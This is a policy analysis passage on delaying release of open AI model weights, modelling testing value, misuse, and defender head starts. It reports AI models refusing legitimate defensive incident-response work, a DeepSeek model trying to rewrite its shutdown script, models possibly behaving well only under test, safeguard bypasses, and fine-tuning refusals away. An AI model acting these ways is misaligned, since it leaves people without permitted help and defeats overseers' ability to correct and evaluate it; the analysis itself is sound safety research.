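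If an open model is ready four months after a closed one of similar ability, delaying its release doesn't hold up an attacker who can get around the closed model's safeguards, because that attacker already has a substitute. An attacker who can't may have to wait a long time for another developer to publish comparable weights. The four-month gap therefore doesn't determine how long a delay postpones misuse. A rule that applied to every developer would make the second attacker wait longer, because it would delay the competing weights too.

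GLM-5.3 shows how much access conditions matter. Anthropic had limited its comparable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected defenders, so most attackers could not use it even as a hosted service. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. If their results hold more widely, unskilled attackers would have found Claude a poor substitute for GLM-5.3.

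*A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August Z.ai announced a two-week delay in releasing the weights for further testing and stronger safeguards, during which only selected security partners would have access. The best open alternative may have been Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 did not run code of its choosing on the target in any of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. The delay may therefore have postponed some attacks that people could not have carried out with Kimi K3, though nobody has measured how many.

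Kimi K3's eleven-day gap between hosted access and published weights probably postponed less misuse. The UK and US institutes first published their assessment four days before the weights came out, and the hosted model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. An attacker with an account might have been able to do much the same. During the gap, Moonshot could still monitor or ban users, which would matter to someone who feared getting caught.

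A high test score also doesn't mean an attacker can use the model effectively. Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models succeeded in six and seven. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, suggests that open models lag more in completing long attacks after setbacks than in basic knowledge. Hardware is another obstacle, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. A small-time attacker may have to wait until another company offers a hosted copy.

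The gap is also hard to measure. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to pass a given score may have been lucky. If testers run more closed models than open ones, the lucky model is more likely to be closed, which makes the gap look longer than it is. In addition, AISI did not tune its set-up to get the most out of the open models, so they may be slightly more capable than its results suggest.

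### What the records show about actual harm

Among the misuses of open models that Kapoor and colleagues reviewed, some of the firmest evidence of harm concerned sexual images. People had already used open image models to make fake nudes of real people and images of child sexual abuse. Delaying the release of a new language model would postpone such harm only if the model made these images easier to produce than the available image models already do.

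Cases of fraud and propaganda are usually not linked to a particular model, because victims seldom know which one was used. Police and bank figures could show whether fraud rose after a release, but it would be hard to tell how much of any increase was due to the new weights rather than older models or other causes.

Cyberattacks have attracted the most attention. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that security researchers were concerned GLM-5.2 would make advanced hacking cheaper and easier. The more capable GLM-5.3 followed in August. Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) quotes his earlier argument that little had visibly changed more than a month after its weights came out. He had concluded that a leak of Mythos Preview's weights in April would have made attacks grow faster instead of causing a sudden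 disaster.

By the end of October, Lambert still largely stood by the argument but admitted to having grown nervous about it. This was after a rush of disclosures of critical software flaws, which people called "Black October", and after the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals over a suspected theft of billions of dollars. Neither event is good evidence about open weights. A defender may have found and fixed a disclosed flaw, and cryptocurrency firms suffered large thefts long before these models existed.

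Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. In a controlled test described in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), GLM-5.3 worked backwards from such fixes to attack six recent releases of the Firefox browser. For about $1,000 of computing, it built an attack that could read files on a user's computer as soon as the user opened a web page. Lambert notes that a real attacker would still have to get victims to visit that page. The test shows that the attack is affordable, but it doesn't measure how many criminals have tried it.

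Public records probably miss more misuse of open models than of hosted ones. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, cites Anthropic's reports of criminals and spies using its models to automate hacking. Anthropic could write those reports because the attackers' requests passed through its servers. When attackers run a downloaded model on their own machines, no provider sees the requests. The lack of similar reports about GLM-5.3 is therefore weak evidence that criminals aren't using it.

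Voluntary records may miss most of the harm from AI misuse, as with the deaths from Vioxx, and nobody knows what share of misuse they capture. An estimate of M(t) based only on confirmed cases is closer to a minimum than to a best guess. But a confirmed case counts only if the attacker could not have done the same with an older model.

Developers can also reduce the harm that a delay would postpone. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before releasing the model's weights. Cutting this data could reduce *m* for every group, including skilled users who can remove a refusal rule. But AISI's December results suggest that the model kept considerable hacking ability.

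### The Hugging Face intrusion

An autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the breach in July 2026. Commey recounts that the response team had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions and work out which passwords and other credentials the agent had reached. Hosted models refused to help, which Hugging Face attributed to safeguards that misclassified its defensive work as an attack. The team completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and running it locally also kept the sensitive records away from outside providers.

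A legal delay on publishing weights would not have stopped the intrusion, because the attacker did not depend on open weights. OpenAI's August investigation identified the main driver as IM1, an internal research model the company had been running with reduced safeguards during cyber tests. But a delay could have made the defence harder. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, so a 90-day wait starting that day would have kept its weights private until 14 September, and Hugging Face would have had to find another model for its defence.

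The case shows that safeguards on hosted models can block legitimate defensive work, and that a downloaded model can sometimes do that work instead. It doesn't show how often this happens or how much time GLM-5.2 saved. Hugging Face did not name the hosted models that refused, and nobody has reported testing an older open model on the same records. If an older model would have worked nearly as well, delaying GLM-5.2's release would have done Hugging Face little harm.

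Hosted providers could also solve part of the problem by approving trusted incident-response teams in advance. Hugging Face recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models while having a tested model ready to run locally. An organisation that had already prepared an older open model would lose less during a delay than one that started looking for a model after a break-in.

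## What each week of testing reveals, and why irreversible release makes it worth more

A delay can prevent severe harm if testers use the time to find a serious fault before the weights become public. L(t) measures this effect. A fault here means anything about the model that would make a disaster much more likely, such as the ability to guide a novice through an attack that only experts can carry out now. Such an ability may also help honest users, so some faults are hard to remove without making the model worse.

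### Waiting without testing

A 30-day delay reveals nothing new about a finished model unless testers have access to it, the tools to examine it and a plan for what to look for. *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator and the developer write this plan while the model is still training. The regulator lists what the developer must show, the developer designs experiments for each item, and the experiments begin when training ends. Without such a plan, testers could spend much of the delay arranging access and deciding what to measure.

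Testers also need a reason to search thoroughly. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that divides its resources between finishing a product and investigating its harms. If the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown but fines the firm once the harm comes to light, the firm has no reason to investigate, because the findings can only hurt it. A mandatory delay weakens one reason to skip testing, since a developer that skips the tests can't publish any sooner. But bad results could still turn a 30-day wait into a much longer one, so the developer may prefer not to search very thoroughly. Outside testers don't have this motive, though they may have less access to the model and less computing power.

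### Findings that can change a decision

Economists value information by how much it improves a decision. If the developer will release the weights on day 30 whatever the testers find, their findings have no value for the release decision, although they may still help defenders. AISI published its results for Kimi K3.1 Pro in December 2026, after Moonshot had released the weights. Unless AISI had shared its findings with Moonshot earlier, they came too late to affect the release.

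Suppose releasing a model's weights would bring $1 billion in benefits, but there is a 4% chance that the model has a fault that would cause $21 billion in harm. Releasing the weights untested has an expected value of $1 billion minus $840 million, or $160 million. If testers find the fault and the developer withholds the weights, society avoids $21 billion in harm and gives up $1 billion in benefits, a net gain of $20 billion. A test that always found the fault and always led the developer to withhold the weights would therefore be worth 4% of $20 billion, or $800 million.

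If the chance of a fault were 6%, publishing without a test would lose $260 million on average, and a careful developer wouldn't do it. The test would then be valuable mainly because it would clear the 94% of models without the fault for publication. L(t) doesn't include this value because it compares a delay with immediate publication.

### How L(t) grows

A simple model of the harm that testing prevents is

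**L(t) = p × H × a × (1 − e^(−rt))**

Here *p* is the chance that the model has a severe fault, *H* is the harm the fault would add minus the benefits lost by withholding the weights, and *a* is the chance that someone can act on a finding in time. The detection rate, *r*, is the chance per day that testing finds a fault that is present but not yet found.

At a detection rate of 0.05 a day, testers find 78% of faults by day 30 and 99% by day 90. If *p* is 4%, *H* is $20 billion and *a* is 50%, then p × H × a is $400 million, L(30) is $311 million and L(90) is $396 million. The second and third months together add only $85 million.

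The formula applies when all faults are equally hard to find. If half instead have a detection rate of 0.1 and half a rate of 0.01, testers would find 60% of the faults by day 30 and 80% by day 90. The easy faults turn up first, so testers who find several in the first week should not expect to continue at that pace.

### When another day stops being worthwhile

Let *c* be the net cost of one more day: the benefits users lose, minus the ordinary misuse postponed and the harm prevented by defenders' preparation. If *c* is constant, testing should continue until the extra harm prevented by another day falls to *c*:

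**p × H × a × r × e^(−rt) = c**

Solving for *t* gives the best length:

**t\* = (1/r) × ln(p × H × a × r / c)**

With p × H × a at $400 million, *r* at 0.05 and *c* at $7 million, the best delay is 20 × ln(20/7), or about 21 days. The first day of testing prevents about $20 million of expected harm, and the 21st prevents about $7 million. The net gain is $113 million after 21 days and $101 million after 30, but a 90-day delay produces a net loss of $234 million.

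The next table changes only the detection rate.

| Detection rate per day | Faults found by day 30 | Best length of testing | Net gain at that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26% | 0 days | $0 |
| 0.02 | 45% | 7 days | $3 million |
| 0.05 | 78% | 21 days | $113 million |
| 0.10 | 95% | 17 days | $208 million |
| 0.50 | Nearly all | 7 days | $339 million |

With these stakes and costs, no detection rate makes the best delay longer than 21 days, because very slow testing isn't worth the wait and very fast testing is soon finished. For a 90-day delay to be best at a daily cost of $7 million, p × H × a would have to be at least $1.7 billion whatever the detection rate, and $12.6 billion at a detection rate of 0.05. An advocate of a long delay therefore can't rely on slow testing alone, and has to argue that the expected harm is very large or that each day of delay costs very little.

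Better testing can also be worth more than extra time. Doubling the detection rate from 0.05 to 0.10 raises the net gain by $95 million, so it would be worth paying up to that much for the additional testers and computing.

### Formal accounts of when to stop

This rule fixes the length of testing before it starts, whereas in most formal models of approval the length depends on the results. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) starts from the statistician Abraham Wald's 1945 solution, in which one person pays for the research and makes an irreversible decision. That person keeps testing while the chance that the product is good stays between two limits, approves it at the upper limit and abandons it at the lower one.

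The numbers above give a rough idea of where the upper limit might lie. Releasing a good model brings a gain of $1 billion and releasing a bad one causes a net loss of $20 billion, so a reviewer deciding immediately would approve a model with at least a 95.2% chance of being good. The example starts at 96%, just above that threshold. After 21 days without a finding, the chance of a fault has fallen from 4% to 1.4%, and one more day of testing no longer prevents enough harm to cover its cost.

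Henry and Ottaviani then distinguish between a developer, who pays for the research and gains from approval whether the product is good or bad, and a reviewer, who decides whether to approve it. Since the reviewer doesn't pay for the research, it demands more evidence than it would if it had to decide immediately. This higher bar leads the developer to give up sooner on doubtful products, including some good ones. Both sides do better if the reviewer commits in advance to a somewhat more lenient standard. When research or delay is costly enough, society may do better still if the developer decides when to stop testing and makes a single request for approval.

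This last result may not apply to AI. It assumes that everyone sees the developer's results, or at least that the reviewer knows how long the research lasted and can verify what the developer discloses. Outsiders seldom know how long a developer has tested a model.

Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, models a regulator that watches evidence of a product's danger accumulate. The true danger sets the average rate at which harm appears in trials, but chance makes the record noisy. If *s* is the variance of the regulator's estimate at the start and σ² measures the noise, the variance after time *t* is

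**S(t) = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²)**

If a month of trials is as informative as everything the regulator knew beforehand, the variance of its estimate of danger falls to half of its starting value after one month, a third after two and a quarter after three. Waiting is worth most when the regulator knows least, so it needs a lower estimate of danger to approve a product early than to approve it later. It never approves immediately, and some products never get approval even though the regulator has no formal power to reject them. It also decides sooner about companies it knows well, sometimes even when their safety record is worse than average. A new developer could therefore wait longer than an established one with an equally safe model.

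Neither model gives the error rate a reviewer should tolerate for a particular disease. Drug trials commonly allow a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) used the harm each disease does to calculate the limit that would minimise total expected harm. It was 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer, where patients have little to lose by trying an ineffective drug, but only 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. In an earlier version with the same title, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) also concluded that a trial should be larger when more people will take the drug, because a mistake then affects more of them.

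At a detection rate of 0.05, doubling *H* in the stopping rule adds 14 days to the best test length, and doubling the daily cost subtracts 14. A model that could help cause a pandemic should be tested for longer than one that could only improve phishing emails. The test should be shorter if many people would lose something important during the wait.

### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

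In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss to do more safety testing, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company asked whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach the "High" level of danger in OpenAI's safety framework, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

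Developers had often tested whether an open model refused dangerous requests, but an attacker with the weights can train the refusals away. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this to its own model. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Rewarding the model for answering unsafe requests brought refusals close to zero while preserving its general ability.

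OpenAI's researchers then tried to make the model as dangerous as possible. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it on specialist questions and on laboratory protocols containing deliberate errors. The trained model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model below the High level, by one point on one of the company's four biology tests and did worse on the others. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols. On four further tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than a DeepSeek model with a browser.

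To test the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 hacking puzzles. Its scores on professional-level puzzles barely changed and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, it completed no attacks without hints. Most of its failures came from poor time management, trouble with tools and stopping too early. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the model did not reach the High level in either field, and the company released it in August.

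A finding of danger could have changed that decision, so the test had value even though the result was reassuring. But the result applies only to that model. A year later, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step simulated attack in one of ten attempts. Wallace and colleagues also say they may have underestimated the danger of gpt-oss because their training data were limited, their tools were simple, and they didn't try restoring the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. On the other hand, they didn't fine-tune the rival open models, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison.

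The study also suggests that *a* may be low if the only remedy is to repair the model. More refusal training would not have stopped this attacker. OpenAI had also roughly halved the material from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, but the model did about as well on biology tests as a similar OpenAI model trained without that cut. When a dangerous skill resists such repairs, testing prevents harm only if someone is willing to keep the weights private.

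### How long testers get, and what they can find

Neither OpenAI document says how many days its testers had, so a detection rate can't be calculated from the gpt-oss work. The dates of some 2026 releases give a rough idea of how much time outsiders get. The UK and US institutes published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 seven days after Moonshot opened hosted access, and Moonshot released the weights four days later. Z.ai allowed two weeks for further testing of GLM-5.3 with selected security partners. Testers may have had earlier private access in either case.

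The Kimi K3 assessment shows that a week can be enough to measure known skills when the institutes can use tests they have already prepared. Finding a danger that nobody has thought of could take much longer. Carpenter and Ezell compare such tests to the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Drug reviewers have an easier task, because they know from long experience that new drugs often damage the liver and have standard ways to measure that damage.

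For a fault that appears at random, the detection rate is roughly the number of relevant trials per day multiplied by the chance that each trial reveals it. If a model does something dangerous in 40% of trials, ten trials will almost certainly show it. If it does so once in 10,000 trials, testers need 500 relevant trials a day to reach a detection rate of 0.05 per day. Running twice as many trials would double that rate, as long as the trials cover the right situations and someone recognises the fault.

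Testers could measure the detection rate directly by planting faults in practice models and recording how long other testers took to find them. If they found half of the planted faults within 14 days, the rate would be about 0.05 per day. This would probably overestimate the rate for real faults, because people can only plant faults they can think of.

### What hosted use reveals

Offering a model as a hosted service before releasing its weights can reveal faults that are too rare for a test team to see. A service with 10 million conversations a day would produce a one-in-100-million failure about every ten days, while a team that ran 5,000 conversations a day would wait an average of 55 years for one. There is some evidence from drugs that wider use helps. Drugs that had already been on sale abroad for a year drew about a third fewer reports of serious adverse events when they reached the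 United States.

Someone still has to notice the failure and report it. If users reported only one in ten of these failures, the first report would come after 100 days on average. The provider can search its records for known warning signs, but a conversation containing an unfamiliar fault may look ordinary.

Hosted use also reveals little about what happens once an attacker removes the safeguards. In Concordia AI's tests, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script far more often without the provider's filters, so an analyst who saw only the filtered service would have underestimated the problem. Hosted use would not show what the weights could do after fine-tuning like OpenAI's on gpt-oss, either. Testers would learn more about those risks from a few days with the unfiltered model and the means to retrain it than from a month of hosted use.

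### Models that behave well in tests

A clean result is also weaker evidence if the model can detect that it is being tested. Carpenter and Ezell warn that training might encourage advanced models to behave well in tests and differently in real use. Repeating the same test for another month would not reveal this, because the model would pass each time.

Suppose that 40% of severe faults never appear in testing and that testers find each of the others at a rate of 0.05 a day. They would find 47% of all severe faults by day 30 and 59% by day 90. If the model started with a 4% chance of having a severe fault, 90 days of testing without finding one would reduce that chance to 1.7%. If every fault were detectable, the same result would reduce it to about 0.05%. A reviewer who ignored the undetectable faults would therefore underestimate the remaining chance of a severe fault by a factor of more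 than 30.

This is a reason to run different tests more than longer ones. Carpenter and Ezell suggest combining tests of behaviour with studies of the model's internal workings and trials in realistic settings. Fine-tuning may also bring out skills that a model doesn't show at first, although OpenAI did not test for deliberate concealment in its work on gpt-oss.

### Why an irreversible release raises the value of waiting

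The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed in 1974 why irreversible choices need extra caution. Someone who builds on a wild area can't restore it if they later learn it was more valuable untouched, whereas someone who waits can still build later. Waiting therefore has an option value, which is the added value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

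Suppose a model's weights would bring $100 million in benefits in the first month and $500 million afterwards. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case attackers would use it to do $5 billion of harm after the first month. By the end of that month, testers will know for certain whether it is dangerous.

| Choice | Result if safe | Result if dangerous | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
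| Publish now, with no way to withdraw | +$600 million | −$4.4 billion | $100 million |
| Wait a month, then publish only if safe | +$500 million | $0 | $450 million |
| Publish now and withdraw if dangerous | +$600 million | +$100 million | $550 million |

Publishing now has a positive expected value, so it passes a simple cost-benefit test, but the expected value of waiting is $350 million higher. If the developer could withdraw the weights, publishing now would be best, because users would get the first month's benefits and nobody would suffer the later harm.

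If the developer waited a month and then released the weights regardless of what the tests found, the tests would have an expected value of zero. Being able to act on the findings raises that value to $450 million, which is the option value. L(t) already includes this amount, because it multiplies a 10% chance of a fault by a net harm of $4.5 billion. Adding a separate option value to L(t) would count the same benefit twice.

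Waiting can be worthwhile even if testing is imperfect. In this example, a month's delay is worthwhile if testing has at least a 22% chance of finding the danger in that time. A detection rate of 0.05 gives a chance well above 22%, and even a rate of 0.01 would be just enough.

Drugs fall between the first and third rows of the table. A regulator can take a drug off the market, as Carpenter and Ezell note, but can't undo injuries that have already happened. Carpenter's earlier model treats approval as irreversible because a recall doesn't restore the regulator's reputation.

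*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models product approval with a second stage, in which the regulator keeps learning after a product goes on sale and withdraws it if enough bad news arrives. The paper recommends a more lenient approval standard when a product could bring society large benefits that its maker doesn't capture, to encourage the maker to do the research. A 2021 revision argued that regulators should approve products for a new disease such as COVID-19 earlier and move quickly to learning from use. The same approach could suit a hosted AI model, which the provider can withdraw. Published weights can't be withdrawn, so later findings can help people defend against the model but can't take it away from attackers.

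However, some harms may appear only through use. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies this case, in which information arrives only after an activity has begun and the activity is costly to undo. If nobody can learn about a fault before the weights are public, a delay has no option value, and the choice is between publishing and not publishing.

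Figueroa and colleagues cite two 2024 models of how quickly society should adopt a risky technology, one by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman and the other by Joshua Gans. They report that gradual adoption is often best because of the potential harms, but that neither model lets firms or regulators choose how hard to investigate. A developer can expand hosted access gradually, or publish a smaller model first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. But once a set of weights is published, anyone can get it, so gradual adoption has to come before publication.

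### Other losses that cannot be undone

A person who dies because a useful model arrived late is also lost for good. The table counts preventing such deaths among the first month's benefits. If that raised the benefits above $450 million, or 4,500 life-years at $100,000 each, publishing now would be better. But a death during the wait doesn't prevent the developer from publishing next month, whereas a developer who publishes now can no longer choose to withhold the model. Option value comes from this difference, and a life lost to misuse counts no more than one lost to delay.

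Waiting can close off options too, because the benefits may never arrive if the developer gives up on the release or a better model replaces this one. Suppose the total benefits are still $600 million, but $500 million of them come in the first month. Publishing now is still worth $100 million, while waiting is worth only $90 million. Option value is therefore a weaker reason to delay a model that will soon be out of date, unless its potential harm is larger or more likely than in this example.

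A rival's release can also make the option worthless. Commey treats the arrival of a substitute as a random event that withholding a model does not prevent. Suppose a dangerous model would cause $10 million of severe harm a day for two years, or $7.3 billion in total. If a rival publishes an equally dangerous model after 82 days, the average time recent open models stayed in the lead, withholding the first prevents only $820 million of that harm. Petropoulos and colleagues report that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable evaluations.

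This reduces *H* only if the rival's model would enable the same harm. Two models with similar test scores may have different faults, and a rival that learns of a dangerous fault may hold its own model back. A single catastrophe could also happen before any substitute appeared. If each developer treats its rivals' next releases as a reason to release its own model, the total danger can grow even if each release adds little. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend judging a model by its absolute risk as well as the risk it adds beyond existing models.

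## What defenders can do during the wait

The remaining term, P(t), covers the harm that defenders prevent by using the wait to prepare. For example, the owner of a computer network can fix flaws that the new model would help attackers find. Drug review has no close counterpart, because an extra month of review might reveal a side effect, but patients can't use that month to make themselves resistant to it.

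Defenders usually need the model itself to find those flaws. If nobody outside the developer has access during a 90-day hold, the people who maintain browsers and servers will know little more on day 90 than on day 1, and P(90) will be close to zero. The developer could still raise it slightly by scanning other people's software and reporting what it finds, and news of a powerful model might persuade some companies to install overdue updates. But most of P(t) depends on staged access, with defenders among the first users.

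### The 90-day rule for software flaws

Security researchers already delay publication to help defenders. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the company that makes it and waits before telling the public. If the researcher published at once, attackers could use the flaw before the company had written a patch, an update that removes it. But the company would have less reason to hurry if the researcher promised never to publish.

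*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models this protected period's effect on how quickly the company writes a patch. The best deadline gives the company time to finish but is short enough to make it start. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the industry's convention is to publish a flaw 90 days after its discovery or, if a patch comes out sooner, about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it.

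The convention protects users only if attackers don't already know about the flaw, nobody rediscovers it before the patch is ready, and users install the patch before attackers can work out the flaw from it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI makes all three conditions less likely to hold, and cites evidence that the time from patch to working attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports a similar argument by Anil Madhavapeddy, who wants open-source projects to release fixes faster.

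The 90-day convention for fixing reported flaws is weak evidence that a 90-day delay on releasing weights would be long enough. A company that receives a flaw report already knows what it has to fix, but defenders who receive a new AI model first have to find the flaws, and there may be thousands.

### The chance that defenders finish first

Commey calculates the chance that early access gives defenders a real head start. Selected defenders get the model at the beginning and finish deploying their protection at a constant rate μ. Sophisticated attackers find a substitute at rate λ, and the developer publishes the weights at time *t*. The defenders succeed if they finish before both the substitute and the publication. The chance of this is

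**h(t) = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)t))**

The fraction is the chance that the defenders beat the attackers if the developer never publishes. The rest of the formula is the chance that at least one side has finished by time *t*.

In one of Commey's examples, the defenders' rate μ is 0.5 a year and the attackers' rate λ is 4, so defenders need two years on average and attackers three months. A one-year window then has an 11.0% chance of success (0.111 × 0.989), and extending it indefinitely would raise that only to 11.1%. Doubling the defenders' speed would raise the one-year figure to 20%, so faster deployment would help far more than a longer wait.

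The table gives the chance of success for this example and for Commey's illustrative baseline rates.

| Defenders' average time | Attackers' average time | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3 months | 3% | 7% | 10% | 11% |
| 146 days | 384 days | 18% | 42% | 59% | 70% |

Assuming a constant rate probably overstates the benefit of short delays, because it makes defenders as likely to finish on the first day as on any later day they are still working. If every deployment in the second row took exactly 146 days, a 30-day or 90-day delay would never succeed, and a 180-day delay would succeed 68% of the time. The formula also models a single typical deployment, and Commey notes that it leaves out fixes that don't work, uneven rollout and leaks by the selected recipients.

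To turn the chance of a head start into P(t), let *R* be the harm that attacks on fixable weaknesses would cause after publication, excluding any harm that testing has already prevented. Let *s* be the share of this harm that would fall on systems the early recipients can protect, and *f* the fraction of it that their fixes would block. Then

**P(t) = R × s × f × h(t)**

If *R* is $500 million, *s* is 50% and *f* is 60%, Commey's baseline rates give P(30) = $27 million, P(90) = $62 million and P(180) = $89 million. If nobody outside the developer has access, *s* and P(t) are both zero.

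### The race between patching and exploiting

Landolt and colleagues model the contest in more detail. A laboratory chooses how long a defender can use a new AI model before an attacker gets it. The two sides then compete over one to three software flaws in seven-day rounds, and each takes one action per round. The defender has to detect a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. Users install the patch over nine weeks, which matches an industry average of 63 days to fix a flaw. The attacker only has to detect the flaw and write code that exploits it. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also work backwards from it to the flaw.

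The chance that an attempt at a step succeeds depends on the AI model. A step with a 25% chance of success per week takes four weeks on average. The table shows the total of these averages for each of the five AI models in the study, assuming that both sides use the same model and the attacker finds the flaw independently.

| AI model that both sides use | Weeks until the attacker has an exploit | Weeks until the defender ships a patch |
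|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 | 35 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 23 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 | 10 |

As the shared model improved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's total losses fell only slightly, from 13.79 to 13.22, where 1 is the damage from exploiting a completely unpatched flaw for one week. Landolt and colleagues attribute this to the defender's extra steps and to installation, which better AI does not speed up in their model.

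The result also depends on the estimated success rates. With GPT-4o, the defender ships a patch four weeks before the attacker is ready, despite having more steps. The attacker gets ahead with later models because the estimated success rates rise proportionally more for building exploits than for writing and testing patches. If those estimates are wrong, giving both sides a better model might not increase attacks.

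Early access makes the defender faster than the attacker again. A defender with Mythos Preview ships a patch after 10 weeks on average, while an attacker who still has Opus 4.6 needs 12 weeks to build an exploit. With two flaws, the best early-access window was 24 rounds, or about 168 days. Compared with immediate publication, it reduced the defender's losses by 3.48 and lowered the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. Withholding Mythos Preview from both sides would leave each with Opus 4.6 and give the defender no advantage.

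Landolt and colleagues then varied the success rates at random, with 150 draws for each of the four upgrades from one model to the next. Early access was the best policy in 80% to 95% of draws.

Those percentages are less reassuring than they look because the success rates are a language model's estimates. GPT-5.1 played five security experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and estimated the rates in each role from published test results. The five estimates probably share the model's mistakes. The random draws covered only the disagreement among the five estimates, which may be much smaller than the real uncertainty.

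The length of the window is even less certain. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on the cost of a delay, so they tried a range of values and chose one for which the best window was neither zero nor the maximum. For the upgrade to Mythos Preview, the best window also rose from 12 rounds to 24 when the number of flaws went from one to two, and real software has far more than two. The researchers describe their result as support for a strategy and don't claim a precise duration.

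The attacker is also assumed to stay one generation behind for the whole window, unable to steal the model or find a substitute, which is like setting Commey's λ to zero. In practice, attackers didn't have to wait the full window. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. A 168-day window starting then would have lasted until 22 September, but Z.ai's comparable GLM-5.3 came out in August.

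Commey's broader comparison gives early access less support. It covers both the benefits of public access and the misuse it enables, and Commey ran it with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. A defender-first window was best in 31% of them, and immediate release with safeguards in 44%. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose and aren't probabilities, but they show how much counting users' benefits can change the answer.

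### What early access has produced

Mozilla used an early version of Mythos Preview to look for flaws in its Firefox browser. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes Mozilla's announcement that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 flaws found this way. An earlier search with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, so the better model may not explain the whole difference. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Mozilla had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, so the model's advantage was speed.

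Not all 271 fixes can be credited to early access, because Mozilla could have run the same search if Anthropic had published the weights that day. Attackers could have run it too, so P(t) includes only the harm that Mozilla prevented by finishing first, and nobody has measured that. Firefox is also a favourable case, because Mozilla controls the code and can send updates directly to users.

About 50 organisations had early access at first, and Anthropic reported in May that they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join. Outsiders can't see how many flaws these organisations have fixed in their own products.

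Results for open-source software are easier to follow, because Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws its models have found there. By 2 November it showed:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| Outside security firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers replied | 3,635 |
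| Maintainers released a patch | 629 |

(Maintainers received 3,225 of the reports directly from Anthropic, without the outside review.)

Maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws reported to them. Many are volunteers, and some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies that fix their own code can patch flaws much faster. Anthropic says customers of its Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, using a model that was already public.

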